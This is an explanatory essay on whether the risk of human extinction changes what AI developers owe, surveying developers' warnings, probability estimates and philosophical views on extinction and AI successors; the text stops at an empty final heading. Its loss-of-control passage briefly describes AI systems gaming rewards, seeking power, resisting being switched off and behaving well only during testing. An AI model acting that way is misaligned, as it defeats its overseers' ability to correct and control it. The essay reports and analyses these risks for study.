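# Does the risk of human extinction change what AI developers owe?

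## What is being asked, and why AI developers are asked it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Leaders and senior staff at several of them have said publicly that later systems of this kcould kill every human being, and the companies continue to build them. This raises the moral question of whether the makers of a product that might end humanity owe other people only what the maker of any dangerous product owes, or whether the scale of the danger changes their duties, and if so, how.

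The puzzle gained wide public attention in September 2026. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI companies were developing the technology at full speed even while they asked for regulation or a global pause.

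Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings about extinction are marketing, because frightening claims make a product sound powerful. Regulation may also suit the firms that already lead. The suspicion has some basis, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. But the question of what developers owe remains whether or not the warnings are sincere. A company that warns of a danger it does not believe in is deceiving people, and one that does believe in it has to explain why it is building the technology.

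Governments, investors and paying customers face versions of the same question, but there are fairly plain reasons to start with developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The panel put developers of general-purpose AI at the top, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most exposed. An opinion poll cannot establish a duty, but developers decide what to train and when to release it, and they see the systems before anyone else does. They also believe that AI could cause human extinction, and someone who thinks his own act may kill other people is in a different moral position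 from someone who has no idea that it might. The company and its staff need not owe the same things, because an engineer can speak out or resign, but usually only the leadership can stop a release.

### Existential risk and extinction risk

An extinction risk is a risk that all human beings die. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct, for example if a tyranny arose that nobody could ever overthrow, or if people permanently lost any say over what happens to them.

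Scholars have not settled on one definition of existential risk, as Vold and Harris (2021) point out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, but few confine the term to extinction. Vold and Harris follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using scope and severity to distinguish existential risks from other global catastrophes. A large pandemic, for example, can reach every country and still leave most people alive and later generations able to recover. Vold and Harris also distinguish direct from indirect extinction. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone outright; if extinction followed, it would more likely come over years, through ruined land and scarcity. They think an indirect route is more probable for AI too.

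The difference matters for ethics because a lasting loss of control might kill nobody, and an argument that rests on the deaths of living people does not cover that case.

Accounts of how AI could bring about such a catastrophe usually describe either misuse or loss of control. In the case of misuse, people employ a powerful system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out how loss of control might come about:

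- Developers train a system to pursue goals, and the goals it acquires differ from the ones they meant. Engineers once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points when it should have been winning the race.
- Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well would tend to seek them. The literature calls this instrumental convergence.
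- A system far more capable than people, or a very large number of cooperating copies, might succeed in getting them, at the expense of people who need the same resources or stand in the way.
- Competition pushes companies to release systems early, and a system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

The main reason to doubt the argument is that it depends on which goals future systems will have. Designers' intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain those goals, so it may not matter much what an arbitrary mind with an arbitrary goal would do. Some researchers doubt that advanced AI needs its own goals at all. Bales and colleagues take these objections seriously and treat the argument as meant to establish plausibility, well short of proof. Vold and Harris reconstruct it premise by premise and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten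 humanity's existence, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### What developers and researchers have said about the probability

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories listed under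 the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include several of OpenAI's co-founders and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The statement contains no probability, assignment of responsibility or request to stop building, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it.

Some of the signatories have been more specific elsewhere, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of their remarks. Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" but gave no figure. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has given estimates as high as 20%, and Hinton has said 10–20%. In May 2026 Jack Clark,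 a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", as NDTV reported.

The figures from autumn 2026 are higher, and their conditions differ. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano gave no number when he joined OpenAI's board in September. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, and that "most people could die". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers any such figure a wild guess and extinction much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

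In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave much higher answers than the rest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of responses ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. That is good evidence that the wording did not produce the result, though the researchers could still be wrong.

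The answers depend greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before the event began, they answered nearly the same question, and their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%.

Other forecasts concern outcomes that are easier to define. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and reports their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises an earlier tournament that matched subject experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction platform.

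| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | Median 6% among experts, 1% among superforecasters |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 2100 | Mean 5%, of which AI accounts for about 3 points |
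| AI experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, without new safeguards |

The last row concerns by far the mildest outcome, although it looks the most alarming at a glance. Single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. Even the catastrophe in the first row would leave up to nine in ten people alive. Because the rows describe different outcomes, the figures don't contradict one another, and averaging them would not give a probability of extinction.

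These estimates don't rest on a frequency either, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Vold and Harris note that this makes claims about existential risk hard to assess with standard risk analysis. Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Technical skill helps less than one might expect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. He also found that experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control, so a figure in the middle may reflect the view of few people. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation put that question to five experts, and three said no.

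Agreement on a number would not be strong evidence for it either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. He thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing. People who work in the same few companies and read the same arguments may also be repeating one another.

The numbers do show that many informed people, including some who run the companies, regard catastrophe as a real possibility. They also show what particular speakers believe, which matters for questions of duty even when the belief is poorly founded. A safety lead who puts the risk at 10% has to be able to justify his work on the assumption that it is 10%. No survey answers the separate question of whether a risk of 10%, 1%, or far less would be too high to tolerate.

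### What "special moral force" could mean

People who say that extinction has special moral force may mean different things. Suppose a developer is ready to release a new model, but its testers cannot rule out that the model would escape human control.

The risk of extinction might make an ordinary duty more demanding. Anyone who sells a product ought to test it first. If the product could kill everyone, the developer may have to test it for a year where another manufacturer would test for a month, and to withhold it on evidence of danger too weak to stop the sale of a toaster. This is still the familiar duty not to endanger others recklessly, and how much care it requires depends on the possible harm.

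The danger might instead supply a new kind of reason. Suppose the managers have already counted every death and injury that the release could cause, and one of them then adds that no human beings would be left. If that is a further reason to hold back, the reason is the end of humanity itself, in addition to the harm to the people who die.

Or the danger might permit the developer to override other duties. Suppose the company has promised an outside evaluator a month to test the model before release. The chief executive now believes that a careless rival is about to release a more dangerous system, and that only releasing the company's own, safer system quickly can prevent disaster. Breaking the promise would ordinarily be wrong, but the chief executive says that protecting human survival excuses it.

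Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, and in practice the claims can conflict. Extra weight makes a developer's obligations stricter, whereas a licence relaxes them. A person can believe that the danger of extinction calls for extreme care but deny that it excuses a single lie. They can also think that the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths, but doubt that avoiding it justifies breaking promises.

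### Three families of ethical theory

Which of these claims a person accepts depends partly on what he or she thinks makes an act wrong in the first place.

Consequentialists judge an act by comparing its results with those of the agent's alternatives. When the results are uncertain, they commonly calculate the act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. For releasing an AI system, that sum includes extinction along with the medicines, wealth and other results the release might bring.

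On rights-based views, each person has claims that others must respect, such as a claim not to be killed and, on many versions, a claim not to be put in serious danger. A better overall outcome does not by itself justify infringing such a claim. Defenders of these views disagree about whether a very small risk infringes anyone's rights, and about whether preventing a disaster can justify infringing them.

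Contractualists, the best known of whom is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Scanlon's version compares the objections of individuals one by one, such as how the release could harm one person against what another would lose from a delay. Small benefits to many people therefore do not simply add up until they outweigh one person's serious complaint.

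## Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

An AI system that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, and the ordinary duty not to kill already covers all of them. The risk of extinction gives developers a new kind of reason to avoid this only if the end of humanity would be bad in some way beyond those deaths. Philosophers mostly use wars and pandemics as examples when they discuss this question, but little in their arguments depends on the cause of extinction.

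### Parfit's three outcomes and the two worlds

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the question its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the difference in badness between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars, as Torres notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), probably because they have the immediate harm in mind. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and people might go on living for a very long time, which the 100% war would make impossible.

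This comparison doesn't isolate extinction, because at today's population the 100% war also kills about 80 million more people, and someone may call it worse for that reason alone. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) removes this difference with a case in which an identical catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each of two worlds. World A has 11 billion inhabitants and World B has 10 billion, so a billion people survive in World A and none in World B. The questions are whether the catastrophe in World B is worse and whether a man named Tom, if he caused both, did anything extra wrong in World B.

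The catastrophe killed the same number of people in each world, and World A has more people left only because it had more to begin with. Someone who thinks Tom did something worse in World B must therefore believe it matters whether anybody is left.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. People conflate the two when they talk about extinction. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death and feel nothing at the thought of no longer existing.

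If a catastrophe gradually kills everyone, each death makes the outcome worse. Philosophers disagree about whether the last death makes it worse by more than the others did, because it also makes humanity extinct.

On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, since nobody exists afterwards to suffer from humanity's absence. Killing everyone is still among the worst things anyone could do, because no act could have more victims, but Tom acts equally wrongly in both worlds. The equivalence view goes naturally with a person-affecting view, which holds that only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally.

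On the further-loss view, the line jumps because the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths. The catastrophe in World B is therefore worse, and Tom has more to answer for there. The size of the jump depends on what the further loss consists of.

Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than our continued survival. The philosopher David Benatar holds that coming into existence always harms a person and that it would be better if there were no more people. Others point to the harm humans do to the rest of nature. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Taylor's remark that the community of living things would probably greet our end with a hearty "Good riddance!" He also cites May, who thinks humans torment so many animals that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable.

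Almost all pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction. Benatar accepts extinction if it happens because people stop having children, but not if it happens through killing. A rare exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has urged its readers to exterminate humanity with engineered pathogens.

One reason to suspect that the line jumps is that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen points out that the main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. This doesn't refute the equivalence view, because an equivalence theorist also counts the decades of life that a catastrophe this year would take from people.

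An equivalence theorist can also agree that dying in an extinction might be worse than dying in another disaster, because the victims couldn't take comfort in the world going on without them. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes the despair and loneliness of the last survivors of a plague. Living people suffer this grief, so it is part of going extinct. Someone may therefore judge a real extinction worse than an equally deadly catastrophe without believing that extinction involves any further loss.

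### What each view implies about an AI that ends humanity

Suppose an AI system causes human extinction and leaves nothing that could count as our successor. The verdicts depend on how it causes the extinction.

| What the AI system does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Most pro-extinctionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Among the worst possible catastrophes | Worse still, because nobody is left | The killing is terrible, the absence of people afterwards an improvement |
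| Kills everyone at once, without pain or warning | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, whether or not death harms the person who dies | Wrong, because nobody agreed to it |
| Convinces everyone, by honest argument, to have no children | Not bad | Very bad | Good, or at least better than carrying on |

The condition in the painless case refers to an old dispute over whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it cannot, because when death comes we no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would struggle to say what is bad about everyone dying suddenly and painlessly. Most people think that death harms people by taking away the rest of their lives. If they are right, the painless case is nearly as bad as the violent one.

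The equivalence and further-loss views disagree completely about the childless case. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist replies that if each person may decide not to have children, everyone may. The case also depends on the system being honest. If it deceived or manipulated people into childlessness, it would wrong them on any of these views, for the same reasons that a swindler wrongs his victims.

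### What the further loss might be

Many people who think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves are thinking of future lives. If humanity survives, trillions more people may live, and if their lives would be good, extinction would prevent all that happiness. Total utilitarians, who hold that we ought to bring about as much well-being as possible, readily accept this argument.

The argument from lost future lives requires two assumptions, one of which is that those lives would be good on balance. Parfit discussed this at the end of the last book published in his lifetime, in a passage Mogensen describes as brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards thinking they would be good, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

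The other assumption is that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many people feel that it makes the world neither better nor worse, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. Johann Frick, another philosopher, defends this intuition and connects it with common beliefs about having children. People commonly think that a couple has a strong reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but few think that a couple does wrong by not having a child who would be happy. Frick also borrows Broome's example of road safety. Planners estimating the value of a safer road count the people it will save but ignore those people's descendants, whose well-being would add up to far more.

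Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer both points. Beliefs about childlessness may partly reflect the idea that people should be free to choose whether to become parents, which is not evidence about the value of the child's life. Road planners also ignore descendants who would have bad lives, which the intuition of neutrality does not permit. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect the planners know too little about those distant lives to weigh them. When a measure is meant to improve future lives, as genetic screening is, people do count its effect on them.

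These replies considerably weaken the case for neutrality, but they leave a puzzle about what people care about when they want humanity to survive. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, sets out a version of this puzzle that Frick discusses. If the point of avoiding extinction is to have more happy people, then many trillions of people living all at once and then dying out would be no worse than the same number living one generation after another. Anyone who prefers the successive generations must care about something besides how many happy people there are in total.

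#### Unfinished projects

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. He still thought it would be a shame if the human story ended soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long projects are unfinished. Knutzen (2023) develops this remark into a theory in *Unfinished Business*. Human beings build on what earlier generations learned, and lately they have done so very fast. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, while relativity, quantum mechanics and the decoding of the human genome all came within about a century. Extinction would end this development when it may have barely begun.

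Knutzen contrasts this with the work of Samuel Scheffler, who stresses that people want the things they value to last. On Scheffler's account, a culture that never changed might be just as good, whereas for Knutzen the loss is the discoveries that nobody will make. Knutzen also thinks that only some goals can give humanity a reason to continue. We ought to make sure that nobody goes hungry, but that is a reason to feed the people who exist, whereas finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for there to be people at all.

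Bennett regarded his own attitude as a personal preference, and Knutzen calls his paper exploratory. I would not base a strict duty on this argument. I find it hard to believe that ending humanity would be wrong mainly because physics would remain incomplete, and the argument doesn't show how many deaths would be as bad as leaving a science unfinished.

#### Debts to the past

Toby Ord, who wrote a widely read book on existential risk, has suggested that past injustice gives humanity a reason to survive, because only later generations can put it right. Knutzen disagrees, arguing that past wrongs oblige people to make amends if they go on living, but are not a reason to keep the species going.

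*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) summarises a different argument, made by Kaczmarek and Beard in 2020. People in the past made grave sacrifices for later generations. Those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist and have lives worth living, so by letting humanity end we would wrong the people who made them. The argument has the advantage of identifying actual people with a complaint, although they are dead. But many of them made their sacrifices for their children and grandchildren, who have already lived. It isn't clear how a debt to them could require humanity to continue for another million years.

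#### The value of humanity itself

Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature. He points to people's capacity for language and rational thought, their responsiveness to moral reasons, their art and science, and their sense of history. Someone who properly appreciates such a thing wants it to last but need not want more of it, so Frick can say that humanity should survive without saying that there should be as many people as possible.

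Finneron-Burns finds a gap in Frick's argument. A person can treasure the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting anyone to build a second one, but humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If we should treasure individual humans, we could do so fully without creating more of them, and humanity would die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She suggests humanity is more like a forest, which we can love without planting another, though someone has to replace its trees. This seems to me a good repair of Frick's argument, since it requires new people and leaves open how many. It also explains why someone might think Tom did something worse in World B, where he felled the whole forest.

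Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, argued that if humans disappear, morality disappears from the physical world with them, because humans are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he concluded that the effects of our actions should be "not destructive of the future possibility of such life", meaning human life. Ord has made a related argument that humans may be the only moral agents who will ever arise in the universe.

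Jonas's rule forbids certain acts, and releasing a system capable of ending humanity would plainly be one of them. Unlike the other grounds, it doesn't require developers to produce a large or glorious future, or to calculate how good that future would be. Its weak point is the step from "morality would have no one to follow it" to "we must make sure that someone does". A world without people would contain no unkept promises and no victims of injustice, and an equivalence theorist will ask who would be worse off in it.

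### Whether people who never exist can have a complaint

The equivalence theorist's question has its most careful treatment in contractualism, which turns on what the people affected could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from coming into existence.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilization.
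- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, the deaths and the traumas as reasons against extinction. On Scanlon's version of the theory, a reason for rejecting a principle must be some individual's own reason. The loss of civilization, apart from what it means to anyone, is not such a reason.

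A separate argument holds that people who would never live have no complaint. To have a complaint against a principle, a person must bear some burden because of it. If a principle allows people not to create a certain child, and they don't, there is no child to bear the burden. Finneron-Burns adds that nobody can have an interest in existing before they exist, since a person has to exist to have interests at all. And if merely possible people could complain, nobody could avoid acting wrongly, because every combination of sperm and egg that never meets would be another person with a complaint.

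It follows that if everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would not be wrong. Killing everyone would be wrong because of what it did to each person.

Beard and Kaczmarek accept much of what Finneron-Burns says about the wrongness of extinction, but they don't think contractualism excludes possible people. They rely on a paper Parfit wrote at the end of his life, in which he held that existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. Existence is good for someone if their life goes well, but it could be better for them only if there were some way things would have gone for them had they never existed, and there isn't. So if we decline to create someone, we may fail to do what would have been good for them, even though we leave nobody worse off.

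Suppose that a child would live only in agony. Most people think we would wrong the child by creating it, and Beard and Kaczmarek expect Finneron-Burns to agree. Her claim that existence is not an interest is then incomplete, because this child clearly has an interest in whether it comes to exist. That interest depends on the kind of life the child would have, and a life can be good as well as bad.

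Finneron-Burns can still reply that the child in agony exists and can demand a justification, while the happy child whom nobody creates cannot. Beard and Kaczmarek say that this assumes what it has to prove, that only a burden, and never a missed benefit, can ground a complaint. The dispute depends on whether there can be a complaint when there will never be anyone to make it, and I find it hard to see what would settle that. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that a contractualist may reasonably deny possible people any claims, but they conclude that contractualism does not require anyone to do so.

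Contractualists who admit possible people deal with the endless grievances by giving claims different weights. A claim to come into existence may be weaker in kind than an existing person's claim to be better off, so existing people take priority. This answers the worry that everyone always acts wrongly, but it also limits how far the reply supports the further-loss view. Contractualists do not simply add up weak claims, even trillions of them, so they can admit possible people without concluding that those people's absence matters more than the deaths of the living.

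### Fanciullo's doubt about extra values

James Fanciullo has a different objection to the further-loss view. He thinks extinction would involve a further loss, but only the loss of the welfare in future lives. Frick's final value, Scheffler's value of humanity and the worthwhileness of past sacrifices would add nothing to it. Fanciullo admits that views with an extra value are more attractive at first sight, but argues that they give no believable answer about bad futures.

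He imagines that people continue indefinitely but that every future life is miserable, with no chance of improvement. Gradual, painless extinction would surely be better. The same seems true if every life falls just short of being worth living. If every life is barely worth living, continuing seems better than extinction. But if those lives were made slightly bad, one at a time, continuing would at some point stop being better than extinction, and the question is where that point lies.

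If only welfare counts, humanity's survival stops being better than its extinction when the bad in people's lives balances the good. Someone who believes that humanity has a value of its own could put that point where total welfare turns negative. But then humanity's supposedly great value makes a difference only when good and bad lives balance exactly, and making a single life slightly worse is enough to cancel it. They could instead put the point where there are many more bad lives than good ones, but Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one such place over another.

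He also considers the reply that the two outcomes are too different to compare exactly. The usual illustration is that neither Bach nor Einstein was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Perhaps a slightly bad future for humanity and extinction are related in the same way. But the difficulty then arises at a different point, since there must still be a point at which the future becomes bad enough to be plainly worse than extinction.

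Fanciullo shows that a value of humanity would need a weight and that its defenders haven't supplied one. This is less damaging than it looks, because almost anyone who cares about two different things faces the same problem. A city that values both an old cathedral and its citizens' comfort cannot say exactly how many cold evenings would justify demolishing the cathedral for fuel, but the cathedral may still have value beyond the warmth it could provide.

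His conclusion also leaves the further-loss view dependent on the claim that adding happy people is good. A reader who accepts both his argument and the intuition of neutrality can identify no further loss, at least among the values discussed here, and ends up close to the equivalence view.

### What this changes for a developer

On every view described here, except those of a few pro-extinctionists such as the Gaia Liberation Front, it would be gravely wrong for a developer to kill everyone. The equivalence view does not call for weaker precautions either. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that being extinct would itself be bad, but they still want health professionals to do more to prevent human extinction because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause.

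The choice between these views does matter if people might die out without anyone being harmed. For example, AI companions might become so agreeable that people gradually stopped having children, fully aware of the consequences and without regret. An equivalence theorist would have no grounds to blame the developer, but on the further-loss view, the developer would have helped to cause one of the greatest losses possible.

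The answer can also change which danger a company should work on. Suppose a developer can build only one of two safeguards. One removes a 1-in-1,000 chance that its system kills 90% of humanity, and the other removes a 1-in-2,000 chance that it kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 7.2 million in the first case and 4 million in the second. If only the deaths count, the company should guard against the catastrophe that leaves survivors. If humanity's absence is a further loss worse than 6.4 billion deaths, and the survivors of the lesser catastrophe would recover, the company should guard against extinction. Someone who counts trillions of future lives will put the loss far above that figure, but Frick's and Jonas's views provide no figure, so anyone who follows them would have to judge how much worse it is that nobody is left.

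## Whose survival counts: human beings or any intelligent successor

An AI system that killed every human being might leave an empty planet, or it might leave a civilization of AI systems that think, feel and enjoy their existence. Philosophers disagree about whether the second outcome would be an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about whose future is at stake.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, but added that such a risk imperils humankind as a whole. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) noted that Bostrom had defined the term in more than one way. The difference between humankind and intelligent life doesn't matter for an asteroid impact that would destroy both. It could matter for AI, because an AI system might itself be intelligent life from Earth. Toby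 Ord defines existential risk by humanity's potential, but *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a philosopher might want the broader meaning. If our descendants slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that alone would not be a concern. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, our extinction would be so bad because humans have unusual intelligence and an unusual capacity for well-being. If an AI had both, its replacing us need not be a catastrophe from that point of view. She adds that even being replaced by an AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe, provided it created large numbers of happy beings.

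The two meanings can lead a developer to opposite choices. Suppose a company can choose between two designs for its next system. A restricted design would stay under human control permanently and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. An open design has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would lead to a vast and happy population of AI systems whether or not humans survive. With eight billion people alive, the open design would cause 320 million more deaths in expectation, so a developer who wants to protect human beings should reject it. A developer whose concern is intelligent life in general may prefer it, because the restricted design would prevent nearly all the good lives that intelligent beings could have had. On Bostrom's definition, the permanent restriction could itself be an existential catastrophe.

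### From equal concern to replacement

Successionism is the view that AI systems should replace human beings. Utilitarians can arrive at it as follows:

1. A given amount of well-being matters equally whoever has it, human or machine.
2. Future AI systems could have well-being.
3. They could get far more of it than humans could from the same energy and materials.
4. Creating new beings with good lives makes the world better.
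5. A world that AI systems took over could therefore contain so much more well-being that it outweighed the deaths of everyone now alive.

Some people hold the further-loss view because extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. But those lives need not be human, so the same reasoning can be used to argue for replacing humans with an intelligent successor.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend the claim about resources in detail. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they describe nine ways in which digital minds could become one. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Its pleasures might also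 be stronger than ours, since its engineers would not have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolution may have given us. Our worst pains may be more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans, by being more numerous and by being super-beneficiaries, who each gain more from life than a human does. A thousand digital minds that each enjoy life as much as a person does are numerous, but none of them is a super-beneficiary. The difference doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, but it does matter to a contractualist, because large numbers don't give any single digital mind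 a stronger complaint than a human has.

Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, and assuming everyone complied, we ought to give them all our resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They don't recommend this, but they warn that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. If a government paid every citizen an equal basic income and counted digital minds as citizens, minds that copied themselves quickly would soon drive the payment below what a human needs to stay alive, and they would also outvote us.

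As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving digital super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would think this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might think it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be enormous by present standards.

The bargain would be hard to sustain, because a utilitarian majority of digital minds would have the same reason to take the 0.01% left to humans as it had to take the rest. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the bargain, but they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents.

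They also point out that timing matters on a person-affecting view. Before super-beneficiaries exist, nobody owes them existence, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm living people. Once they exist, they have claims like anyone else. Someone who holds this view should therefore want developers to settle whether such minds should exist before building them.

### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

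Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, often argue for delaying advanced AI. They say that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, whereas a delay would lose only a few years of it, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies waiting.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replies that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could end civilization, but AI systems that killed or displaced us might continue it and fill it with well-being. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI therefore needs a further premise, such as that AI systems would not be conscious, would suffer, or would care less than humans do about creating good lives. Barnett accepts that someone could argue for such a premise, but he thinks advocates of delay seldom do. He suspects that most of them simply want the human species to continue.

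In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett compared three moral perspectives and concluded that a long delay was clearly beneficial under only one, which he did not find compelling. He thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them. But that objection is about those people, and it has to be weighed against whatever AI might do for them. A commenter on the post replied that the kind of beings that come to exist might matter much more than their number.

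Barnett has found a gap in the argument for delay, but uncertainty about AI successors still gives a utilitarian some reason to wait. Nobody knows whether the systems that might replace us would feel anything. If they felt nothing and created no one who did, replacement would destroy everything a utilitarian values, and nobody could undo it. So even a utilitarian who thinks AI successors are as likely to be better than us as worse has reason to wait, if waiting is likely to show which they would be and wouldn't sacrifice too much. But if they turned out to be better, a utilitarian would have reason to stop waiting, which is a problem for anyone who wants humans to survive.

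### Hendrycks's charge against people inside AI companies

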